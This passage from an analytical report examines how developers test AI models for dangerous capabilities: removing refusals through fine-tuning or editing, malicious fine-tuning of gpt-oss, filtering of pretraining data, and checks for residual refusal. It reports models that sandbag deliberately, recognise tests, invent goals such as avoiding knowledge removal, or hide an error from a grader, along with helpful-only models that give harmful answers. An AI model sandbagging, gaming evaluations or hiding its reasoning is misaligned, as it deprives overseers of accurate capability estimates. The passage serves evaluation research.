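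| Quality of answers to harmless questions | Baseline | Typically 10 to 30 points lower after further training, about the same after editing | The loss from further training shrinks as models grow |

The gap widens with model size because larger models know more and comply once their refusals are removed. Suppose removing refusals raises compliance from 5% to 90% in both the smallest and largest models. The smallest model's effective capability then rises from about 0.03 to 0.50, and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.77. An evaluator who tested only the original versions would find almost no difference between the two models.

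The accuracy figures make the small models look more knowledgeable than they are. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always picking the longest answer, which requires no knowledge of biology, scores 46% on the same biology test, only nine points below the smallest Llama's 55%. Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that their formula multiplies results from two different sets of questions. If a model is worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones, the formula overstates what it can do.

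The results on answer quality matter more for choosing a test version. Further training left multiple-choice accuracy intact but made written answers worse, so an evaluator who checked only that score would miss the damage. Using this version on a test that requires long written answers or many steps could underestimate the model's ability. Editing the internals did no visible harm to the trivia answers, but trivia is much easier than planning an experiment. The toolkit also could not apply this method to the 405B model.

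Editing a model to remove its refusals does not always work. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) applied a simple edit to ten open models, six of them variants from Maini and colleagues' safety pretraining project. They gave every model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the edit. The variant that combined all the pretraining measures still refused most of the harmful requests afterward. Another variant, trained on filtered and rewritten text but without tags or refusal dialogues, had the highest refusal rate on harmful requests before the edit but lost many of its refusals. A model's original refusal rate is therefore a poor guide to how well an edit will work.

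Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that refusal training alone is the most fragile protection. But none of their six variants had refusal dialogues without the other measures, so comparing the variants doesn't show how refusal training performs alone. Among the ordinary open models, Llama 3.3 and GLM-4 lost refusals, while Qwen3 lost none.

Refusal can also be harder to remove from models that reason in writing before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that one small reasoning model's written reasoning helps sustain refusal, which makes simple edits less reliable than in ordinary chat models.

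### Testing the released model with its refusals in place

A safeguards-off configuration takes almost no work to set up, because the developer only has to switch off the outer classifiers. Outside testers can use it if the developer gives them access. The refusal training is still in place, so the model may refuse some tasks, and its score can understate its ability by as much as the refusal rate.

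Evaluators can test the ordinary public version of a model if it hardly ever refuses. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with the public version of o3 on hacking tests, rather than a helpful-only version, because o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. Refusals could have lowered its score by at most 0.7 percentage points. For the biology comparison, they used helpful-only o3. Evaluators can reasonably choose different versions for different subjects if they measure the refusal rate on each test.

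Outsiders studying a closed model often have to work around its refusals. They can ask harmless proxy questions, as Bowen and colleagues did, or use jailbreaks and resampling, as Wallace and colleagues did when other developers' models refused their most explicit biology questions. These methods are cheap and anyone can use them, but failing to elicit a capability is weak evidence that the model lacks it, since a better jailbreak might have worked.

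Proxy questions usually give a lower bound on a model's ability, as in Bowen and colleagues' study, but they can also overstate it, as the longest-answer trick shows. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by discarding every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868 questions. They also used a harder format in which the model judged each answer separately and could not compare them.

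### Models that never learned the material

Removing refusals reveals an ability only if the model has it. Some developers filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data, and a model trained on what remains can fail questions about that material even when it makes a full attempt to answer. Such a model may also be more likely to make the attempt. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, the base models trained only on safe text were the most likely to comply with harmful prompts.

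O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI and the open research group EleutherAI, trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch to see how durable this ignorance is. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8% of the pretraining data. The filtered models scored at chance on the harder question format and showed no measurable loss on unrelated subjects.

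For comparison, the researchers took a model trained on unfiltered data and applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. On ordinary tests, this suppressed biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text undid much of the circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of training on biology papers related to the threat, whereas protections added after pretraining have usually failed within several hundred steps.

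An evaluator who saw only the first set of scores would have concluded that both models lacked the knowledge to the same degree, but one still had most of it. A test that included fine-tuning, as Clymer and colleagues require, would have revealed the difference.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still do well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, and combining it with filtering gave the best overall protection. However, none of the models withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. An evaluator therefore has to test a filtered model both with and without a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model that relies on search may offer limited extra help, because a person could use the search tool directly.

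"Filtered" can mean very different things in practice.

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine, which they used as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. In their largest models, the filter slowed learning of the subject so much that reaching a given level would take 7,000 times the computing power.
- At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline.
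- OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability that had not had this reduction, after training both to stop refusing. They found no sign that gpt-oss was worse at biology.

A developer's statement that it filtered the data therefore doesn't replace a test. Rathi and Radford found that developers can still train a filtered model in how to respond to a subject it never learned, so a refusal doesn't show that the model could have answered.

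### Training towards the harmful domain

Attackers can improve a model once its developer publishes the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that they can fine-tune an open model for harmful uses as well as undo its safety training, and that the original developer cannot monitor what they do. A helpful-only model's score reflects what attackers could do with a model that complies, but not what they could do after training it to be better at virology or hacking.

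Several researchers therefore want pre-release tests to include that training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists performance after adversarial fine-tuning among what to evaluate before release. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also assumes that attackers could fine-tune the weights of specialised biology models on public data.

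Before OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, a strong training system and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but could not build such a model from scratch. They started from a near-final checkpoint and made one version that simply complied with requests and others that they also trained for biology or hacking, with access to a web browser. They call this "malicious fine-tuning" and did not release the resulting weights.

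The biology results show how much refusals can hide a model's capabilities. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored 0 because it refused, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. Refusals were rare on the other biology tests, which used harmless questions. On one of these, which involved finding errors in laboratory protocols, the fine-tuned model scored below the expert baseline of 54%, even though OpenAI had added training aimed at that weakness.

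The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than helpful-only o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, then a leading open-weight model. These results helped OpenAI decide to publish the weights, because it had judged o3 to be below its High threshold for biology. It concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available from open models without advancing the frontier much.

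Training for hacking achieved much less. The original gpt-oss never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned version did slightly better on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. In simulated computer networks, where a model must chain many steps, all the models scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and abandoning promising approaches, which training on hacking did little to fix.

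Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model's score on the professional challenges would rise to 75% if it had 367 tries at each and needed to succeed only once. They thought that many tries might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws, but risky for anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

The study partly supports both sides of the argument about helpful-only models. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, which suggests that a helpful-only version with good tools can show most of the gain when a model has already had extensive training. But this is one model from 2025, and the result depends on how good the further training was. OpenAI says that training may have fallen short because its training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, its tools were basic, and it did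 not try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out. Attackers can keep trying to improve on all of these for as long as copies of the model exist.

OpenAI's comparisons with other open models were also uneven. It maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss but not DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. This makes gpt-oss look further ahead of its open rivals than it probably was, which weakens the case for release. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that if every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could reach a severe level of risk without any single one standing out. They therefore recommend considering absolute risk as well as comparing a model with existing ones.

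### Matching the version to the claim

A developer that claims a closed model lacks a dangerous capability can make its most credible case by testing a helpful-only version, made from a late checkpoint and given good tools. If it intends to publish the weights, it should also fine-tune that version towards the harmful domain. Outside researchers with an open model can remove its refusals by more than one method and compare the scores, since further training and editing fail in different ways. Researchers with only public access to a closed model can rarely show that it lacks a capability, though they can show that it has one.

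| Version | What it measures | Who can use it | Cost | Tendency to understate ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from before refusal training | What the model had learned by that stage | The developer, or anyone if the base weights are public | Almost none, if it exists | Often large, because it lacks later training and may refuse |
| Helpful-only model trained for the purpose | What the finished model can do when it complies | The developer and testers it admits | An extra training run and checks | Usually small, larger if training damaged the model |
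| Released model after further training to remove refusals | What an attacker with the weights could get cheaply | Anyone with the weights | Low | Moderate on written answers, especially in small models |
| Released model after editing to remove refusals | The same | Anyone with the weights | Very low | Small if the edit works, large if refusals survive |
| Safeguards-off configuration | Willingness and ability together | The developer and testers it admits | Almost none | Up to the full refusal rate |
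| Released model questioned around its refusals | Mostly knowledge, through proxy questions | Anyone | Low | Usually large for complex tasks, though guessing can inflate multiple-choice scores |
| Helpful-only model with fine-tuning towards the harmful domain | An estimate of the worst case | The developer, or anyone with the weights and enough money | High, potentially over a million dollars | Smallest, though attackers may find better methods |

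## Checking that the version complies and has kept its abilities

A model trained to comply with everything may still refuse on some subjects, or the training may have made it worse at ordinary work. The model may also comply but underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging. Evaluators need to check for all three problems before they rely on a low score. It helps to check in that order, because a refusal can look like lost ability, and lost ability can look like sandbagging.

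*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* reports problems in all five existing models that the researchers tested: helpful-only versions of three Claude models, Zhao and Dong's Jinx version of Qwen3-32B, and a Qwen3.5 model whose refusals someone had removed by editing its internals. In the table, "misaligned" means that the model gave harmful answers to harmless questions or expressed worrying aims, such as world domination.

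| Model | Main problems reported |
|---|---|
| Jinx (Qwen3-32B) | Often badly misaligned; regrets complying when questioned; agrees with users' delusions; still refuses some politically sensitive questions |
| Edited Qwen3.5 | Somewhat misaligned; agrees with users' delusions; gives slanted answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 | Occasionally misaligned; agrees with users' delusions |
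| Helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sometimes refuses harmful requests; regrets complying when questioned |
| Helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 | Refuses some harmful requests; agrees with users' delusions; sandbags much more than the ordinary model |

### Does it still refuse?

Residual refusal is refusal that persists in a version meant not to refuse. To check for it, an evaluator gives the model harmful requests like those in the capability test and counts how many it declines. If a helpful-only model answers all 200 requests in a check, its true refusal rate could still be about 1.5%, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of answering them all. When there are no refusals, dividing 3 by the number of requests closely approximates the upper 95% confidence limit on the refusal rate.

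A refusal rate of 1.5% is low enough for a capability test made up of single questions, unless the version's score is within 1.5 points of the danger threshold. But on tasks with forty steps, a model that refuses 1.5% of steps at random would refuse at least once in about 45% of its runs. To be confident that refusals spoil no more than 5% of runs, the evaluator needs to see 59 complete runs in a row without a refusal.

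The calculation also assumes that refusals are random, but they often cluster by subject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a version of o3-mini that OpenAI had trained without safety data. It still refused in some domains, although it was often easier to jailbreak there than the original o3-mini. If an evaluator divides 200 requests evenly among ten subjects, each subject gets only 20, and zero refusals in 20 are still consistent with a true refusal rate of 14%. An evaluator who wants to make a claim about virology therefore needs a large set of virology requests.

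The helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail a check like this. It sometimes refused the harmful requests that accompany the StrongREJECT grader, as well as requests in several other tests. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 did the same to a lesser extent. Anthropic has not made public how it trained these versions, so the researchers could not trace the cause.

An evaluator still needs to check that a model complies when its developer describes a test as running without safeguards. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues' *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) reports several results from Meta's tests of its Llama 3 models "without guardrail mitigations". The guardrails were separate filters such as Llama Guard 3. Without them, the models still generally refused severe requests for help with cyberattacks. In the tests of malicious requests and malicious code, they complied between 1% and 26% of the time. Those tests measured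 resistance to misuse, so leaving the refusals in place made sense.

Wan and colleagues switched to helpful-only versions of Llama 3 to measure skill at spear-phishing, which means tricking a particular person into compromising their own security. Human graders gave the largest Llama 3 model 2.62 out of 5 for persuasiveness and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. GPT-4 Turbo was presumably the public version, with its refusals intact. Refusals could only have lowered its score, so they can't explain its lead. The gap is uncertain, though, because the graders rated only ten conversations per model.

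A low refusal count can also hide useless answers. Qwen models learn in training to avoid questions that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In the discussion under *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, one of the researchers gives figures for Qwen3.5 before and after someone edited out its refusals. The original refused 21% of the sensitive questions, followed the party line on 72.5%, and gave uncensored answers to 6.5%. The edited model refused none, but it followed the party line on 96.5% and gave uncensored answers to only 3.5%. Judged by refusals alone, the edit would have looked like a complete success. Experts who read a sample of the answers, as they would to catch faked compliance, would have seen the problem.

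A check that sends one request at a time can miss refusals that appear later in a conversation. After giving a harmful answer, Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often disavowed it as inappropriate when the user asked about it. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had not learned the new behaviour deeply. These disavowals could matter a lot in expert red-teaming or a trial with novices, where people talk to the model for hours, because a model that disavows its last answer might stop helping. The check should include follow-up questions. Switching languages caused less trouble in this study, as models that the researchers trained to comply in English also complied with most harmful requests in Chinese.

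### Has it lost ability?

To find out whether the training damaged the model's abilities, an evaluator can give the helpful-only version and the release candidate the same harmless questions. Neither should refuse them, so a difference in scores should reflect a difference in ability.

Suppose the release candidate answers 74% of 400 questions correctly and the helpful-only version answers 71%. The measured loss is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way for a test of this size, so the true result could be anything from a 3-point gain to a 9-point loss. The developer can't reasonably say the two versions are equally capable. If the helpful-only version then scores 45% on a weapons test with a danger threshold of 50%, a 9-point loss would be enough to put a dangerous model below the threshold.

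The margin of error shrinks if the evaluator compares the two versions' answers question by question. In this example the release candidate got 296 questions right and the helpful-only version 284. Suppose only the release candidate was right on 24 questions, and only the helpful-only version was right on 12. The net loss is still 12 questions, or 3 points, but the margin of error is now about 3 points, because the versions got the same result on the other 364 questions and those add no noise to the comparison. The true loss is probably between zero and 6 points.

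The evaluator should set the pass mark in advance, at the largest loss that would not change the conclusion of the capability test. If that is 5 points, the helpful-only version passes only when the whole uncertainty range for the loss is below 5. Here it fails by either method, even though the measured loss is only 3 points. With the same measured loss, the test would need about 3,800 questions for the version to pass if the evaluator compared only the totals, or roughly 860 if the evaluator compared individual answers and the two versions' answers kept disagreeing at the same rate.

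The harmless questions also have to require the same kind of work as the dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues found that training away refusals could make written answers worse while leaving multiple-choice scores intact. Long projects can also expose differences that shorter tests miss. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares it with another Anthropic model, Mythos 5, which did about equally well on automated biology tests. Anthropic then asked each model to plan and run a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins that bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in both of its attempts, producing 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other. Three runs are very few, and neither model was a damaged version of the other. But if helpful-only training had caused a similar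 weakness, a question-and-answer test might well have missed it.

Some damage is harder to recognise as lost ability. Four of the five models in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* tended to support users who expressed delusions. The researchers suggest that training a model not to refuse can also train it not to question absurd statements. In a trial with novices, such a model might accept a mistaken plan that the release candidate would have corrected, and the trial would then underestimate how much the release candidate could help. Editing a model may have a related effect, since a commenter on the study reports that an edited model repeated popular falsehoods more readily, although a probe of its internals indicated that it still represented the true answers. This result is informal, but it is a reason to include questions with false premises in the comparison.

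Developers also have to show that the version they tested is comparable to the one they release. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran its slowest biology studies (expert red-teaming and trials with human participants) on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. The model's *System Card* (2026) says that scores on automated tests gave the company confidence that the snapshot's dangerous capabilities were comparable to those of the released model. This method is reasonable for studies that take weeks, but automated tests may not reveal a difference in how well the two versions advise people over a long conversation.

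Anthropic reports the highest score that any snapshot achieved on the automated tests. This helps in some cases where helpful-only training has made the model worse at a task, because the ordinary version's higher score counts. But if the ordinary version refuses the task, the highest score may come from the damaged version.

### Does it hold back?

A model can deliberately underperform on a test when a good result would have consequences it has some reason to avoid. One way to measure this is to give it problems it can certainly solve, once with no such consequence and once with information that a high score would interfere with a goal. If accuracy falls only in the second case, the model is sandbagging. As with the check for lost ability, evaluators can set the largest acceptable drop in advance and pass the model only if the whole range of uncertainty around the measured drop is below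 that limit.

*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* repeated a published test of this kind, which uses simple arithmetic. Most of the helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less. The exception was Claude Opus 4.5, whose helpful-only version sandbagged much more often than the ordinary one when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) gave the model a goal that a high score would threaten.

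The models' written reasoning helps explain the difference. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often identified the set-up as an evaluation and rejected it, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. Training that version to comply with everything may also have made it more obedient to the goal in the prompt. If so, the result doesn't imply that it would underperform on a biology test with neutral instructions. Evaluators should still check that nothing in their prompts or supporting files gives the model a reason to score badly. The ordinary model's better result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it depended partly on recognising the test.

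For dangerous tasks, the evaluator doesn't know in advance how well the model can do, so it is harder to tell whether a score is too low. Evaluators can compare checkpoints. A model usually improves during training, so a sharp drop on one task needs an explanation. They can also read the transcripts of the test, including any written reasoning, for signs that the model chose a worse answer, and Anthropic does both.

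### Side effects of training a model to comply

Helpful-only training can also change how a model behaves on harmless requests. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied whether safety training affects how easily this happens, using a helpful-only GPT-4o for comparison. OpenAI had made this version by filtering safety-related requests and refusals out of the post-training data and then rewarding the model for answering every query.

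The helpful-only model was sometimes misaligned before the experiment began. On 44 prompts meant to bring out misaligned behaviour, Wang and colleagues classed 7% of its responses as misaligned. In about half of these, the model recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. Most of the others were unsolicited insults or reckless instructions for dangerous activities. The researchers attribute this to the helpful-only training, which had included giving cruel insults and instructions for self-harm, although the model had not become generally malicious.

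Further fine-tuning sometimes made the misalignment worse. After training on harmless answers written by people, or on examples of cheating at coding tests, the misalignment score rose to as much as three times its original level, about 21%. Other harmless datasets left the score about the same or lowered it. The bad answers were still mostly of the same types, and the model remained coherent. Wang and colleagues do not know whether other helpful-only models react similarly. If they do, a developer who fine-tunes a helpful-only model on biology or hacking to estimate the worst case should then check its behaviour again, especially if people will talk to it in a trial.

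Misalignment is a poor guide to whether a model will sandbag, so an evaluator has to test for the two separately. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, Jinx was the most misaligned of the existing models but did not sandbag unusually often. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more than its ordinary counterpart, but the paper does not list it among the misaligned models.

To find out what causes these problems, the researchers trained their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They used examples of compliance with harmful requests, and mathematics problems to maintain general ability. These models had many of the same faults, and generally became more misaligned as training went on. When the researchers replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, serious misalignment did not appear, so the harmful examples were probably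 responsible. The source of the examples also affected how misaligned the models became. A commenter who ran similar experiments for a week found much less misalignment when the example answers were plain than when they were enthusiastic or openly obedient.

Base models trained to follow instructions using only mathematics learned to follow other instructions too, but some still often refused harmful requests. Training them on harmful examples often produced more misalignment than the same training did in a model already trained as an assistant.

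### Teaching the model why it complies

The researchers had more success when they taught models a consistent helpful-only character. They wrote a "constitution", a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave, and added questions about it to both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning. For a second set of models, they also trained on documents they had generated based on the constitution.

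Both methods kept compliance with harmful requests high while reducing misalignment and expressions of regret. The models also became better at refusing when a system prompt told them to, which most existing helpful-only models could not do. The researchers looked for signs that the training had only hidden the misalignment, for example by asking the models about power just after they answered harmful requests. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on synthetic documents but stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models.

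However, training on the synthetic documents made models sandbag on the arithmetic test significantly more often than the ordinary models or the researchers' other helpful-only versions did. They occasionally did so even when the prompt gave them no goal, and in their reasoning they then referred to one they had invented, such as being deployed or avoiding having knowledge removed. These models had the most consistent character and rarely expressed regret, but the versions trained only on questions about the constitution look like the better choice for measuring dangerous capabilities.

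Character training has other limits. All the new models still tended to agree with users' delusions, despite training meant to prevent it, and they behaved worse when they answered without reasoning first. Some described themselves as ordinary harmless assistants when asked how they had been trained. The researchers also had to specify each desired behaviour separately, because a general instruction to be helpful-only did not produce them all. They tried the method only on Haiku 4.5 and two fairly small Qwen models, so a developer using it on a larger model would need to repeat all three checks.

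### Reading the transcripts

Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from the dangerous-capability evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, covering the final model, two partly trained snapshots and a helpful-only snapshot. If it had run an evaluation on a helpful-only version, it sampled only that version's transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave each transcript a sandbagging score, based on refusal, deliberate inaccuracy, low helpfulness or any sign that the model had considered these, and a separate concern score for anything strange or concerning. A researcher reviewed every transcript with a sandbagging score above zero or a concern score of at least 3 out of 10, and found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

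If the grader had caught every case, finding none in 1,000 transcripts would suggest that the model sandbagged in no more than about 0.3% of them. If it caught only half the cases, the limit would be about 0.6%. A model might also hold back on just one important task. If the transcripts were spread evenly across 200 tasks, only about five would come from that task, and the grader would have to recognise at least one of them to detect the sandbagging.

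Anthropic therefore also looked for tasks on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. It flagged a task if the earlier snapshot's 30th-percentile result beat the later snapshot's 70th-percentile result. It flagged eight of the roughly 200 tasks with enough data.

| Tasks with a drop | Anthropic's explanation |
|---|---|
| Three on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Later ordinary snapshots refused; the helpful-only snapshot did not refuse and scored highly |
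| Two on AI research | Scores were already near the maximum, and models could gain points by exploiting flaws in the tests |
| One on hacking | A quirk of the model's behaviour that did not affect its success when it had more room to work |
| Two more on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | No clear explanation; probably harmless variation in behaviour |

The three drops caused by refusals show how the first check supports the last one. Without a helpful-only version to compare, Anthropic could not have been sure that the model still had those abilities. The two unexplained drops are harder to dismiss because refusals on those tasks were very rare, and Anthropic judged the drops harmless from what it calls a cursory investigation and from its other evidence. Opus 4.6 would not quite pass a strict standard that required an explanation for every drop.

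For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reviewed 850 transcripts: 500 from biology and chemistry tests of a helpful-only snapshot, 200 from hacking tests of the final model and 150 from AI research tests of a near-final snapshot. The grader gave 18 of them a concern score above 1 out of 10. In 16 of these, the model found a way to score higher on a hacking or AI research task but chose not to use it because it would be cheating or would defeat the purpose of the task. This lowered its score, but the lost points matter to a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability only if the shortcut required a dangerous skill.

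The other two involved designing DNA that would get past the screening systems of companies that make it to order. In one, the model considered mentioning some limitations of its answer and possible fixes, decided they were outside the task, and left them out. In the other, after trouble with its tools, the model announced one approach and then submitted an answer based on another. Anthropic concluded that it generally saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results. The model that left out the fixes may have been following its instructions narrowly, but it withheld information that could have improved the answer. It would be worth rerunning that task with an explicit request for every known fix.

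### What a transcript review can miss

Reviewers can detect sandbagging in a transcript only if the model writes something that indicates it. Anthropic acknowledges that its review of Opus 4.6 could easily have missed subtle sandbagging that the model never put into words. The company thinks current models are unlikely to sandbag consistently without sometimes mentioning it, but is less sure about more capable ones. Using one Claude model to grade another may weaken the review further, because the two might overlook the same things.

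Some evidence suggests that the visible reasoning is incomplete. Anthropic examined Opus 5 with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions. In one case, the model was checking expenses and found that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt had not mentioned a grader. The final answer counted the receipt twice without a note. Anthropic took most of the transcripts in this analysis from an early snapshot and chose ones it had already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common such cases are. The tool's descriptions could also be wrong.

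A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The Opus 5 system card reports AISI's tests of whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of the main runs. But when AISI showed it pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic imitation, and asked which was which, it was right 95% of the time. An evaluator who searched the transcripts for such remarks would have greatly underestimated how well the model could recognise a test when asked.

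According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report also warns that models may recognise evaluations more often than researchers can detect. The Risk Report says that people could instruct a model to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, or a model could do so deliberately without being told to. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, partly by basing them on real internal transcripts.

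Developers with access to a model's internals can also look for sandbagging without relying on what the model writes. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with being tested and measured how the model's behaviour changed. If the model had been holding back because it recognised the test, its score should have risen. A preliminary study of this kind found no evidence of sandbagging on LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, but it was not one of the dangerous-capability evaluations Anthropic's safety policy requires.

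## What the main developers test and report

To judge a low score, outsiders have to rely on what a company publishes about the model version it tested. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long system cards, but both switch versions between tests, so readers have to check which version was used for each result.

### OpenAI's written standard

OpenAI's policy on severe risks is its Preparedness Framework. Under the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI gave each model one risk score before safeguards and another after them. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower. The o1 system card reported results for the model both before and after safeguards.

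The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaces the two scores with two documents. A Capabilities Report covers whether the model has reached a High or Critical threshold, and a Safeguards Report covers whether the protections are good enough. OpenAI says it intends to run the capability tests on a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", which may have to be a separate variant. Such a version is a pre-mitigation model in the strict sense of the term. OpenAI also intends to use the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organises its work on long tasks). If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the tests may include fine-tuning, as they did for gpt-oss four months later.

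OpenAI does not say what rate counts as negligible. The company promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each risk category and its reasoning about release. It does not promise to publish refusal rates, although readers can work out some of them from the GPT-6 Astra system card.

### Counting refusals as correct answers

In September 2026, OpenAI ran its main biology tests of GPT-6 Astra on a version trained to refuse, rather than one with negligible refusals. These tests help determine whether a model reaches the High threshold, which means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI used probes to find the refusals and published a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

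| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

The adjustment changes the outcome of the tacit knowledge test, which covers things people usually learn only by working in a laboratory. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly. On another 16, it refused or gave a safe but incomplete answer. It needed 48 correct answers to reach the threshold, so it would have had to get 10 of those 16 right. That seems likely, because it got 86% of the other 44 right.

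With the adjustment, Astra exceeded the threshold on three of the four tests, and OpenAI treated it as High. Only the test on published protocols gives any evidence that Astra lacks the capability, since even the adjusted score is almost 9 points below the threshold.

Counting refusals as successes is a cautious substitute for a helpful-only test when deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards, but it is a poor way to track progress. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, which raised its adjusted scores, and OpenAI attributes most of the large increases to safety training. The method also departs from the 2025 framework, because a model that withholds full answers to 27% of the questions on a test does not have a negligible refusal rate.

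### OpenAI's helpful-only biology tests

OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. The company has trained its models to refuse much of the work this would involve, so for these tests it also reports results from a helpful-only version of Astra.

| What the model had to predict | OpenAI's threshold | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only Astra |
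|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations affect the human protein SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter cells through which mammals' ACE2 proteins | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside its host's DNA (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

A fourth test asked the model to predict whether altered virus shells would assemble. OpenAI reports a score of 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600 and gives no separate result for the helpful-only model.

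Removing refusals made little difference to the three scores in the table, and both versions scored well below the thresholds. Together, these results are better evidence that Astra is below Critical than the ordinary version's scores alone. However, the thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. The helpful-only version's lower score on SHP2 could be due to chance or slight damage from its training, and OpenAI uses the higher of the two scores.

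A helpful-only model's score of zero can still be hard to interpret, as in an older protein test that OpenAI is retiring. The model received five candidate proteins and had to find those that would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but the model was not supposed to know that. Both versions of Astra scored 0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. Refusals can't explain the zero, because the helpful-only version got it too. But the zero doesn't show that Astra knows less about proteins than someone guessing, who would presumably score about 20% by naming one candidate at random each time. OpenAI also found that some checkpoints had worked out the number of binders from a label left in the test environment.

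When SecureBio tested Astra for OpenAI, it had a pre-release checkpoint, a helpful-only checkpoint and two configurations with safeguards. For its question sets, it used the pre-release checkpoint and calculated accuracy only on the questions that the model didn't refuse. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) by this method. That score is an accurate estimate for the full test only if the refused questions were about as hard as the others.

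SecureBio used the helpful-only checkpoint for some longer tasks. When reproducing published biological AI models from their papers, the checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of getting dangerous DNA orders past screening, it scored 0.728, compared with 0.726 for a helpful-only version of Sol. Different refusal rates are unlikely to have distorted the screening comparison much, because both models were helpful-only.

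### Astra's hacking scores

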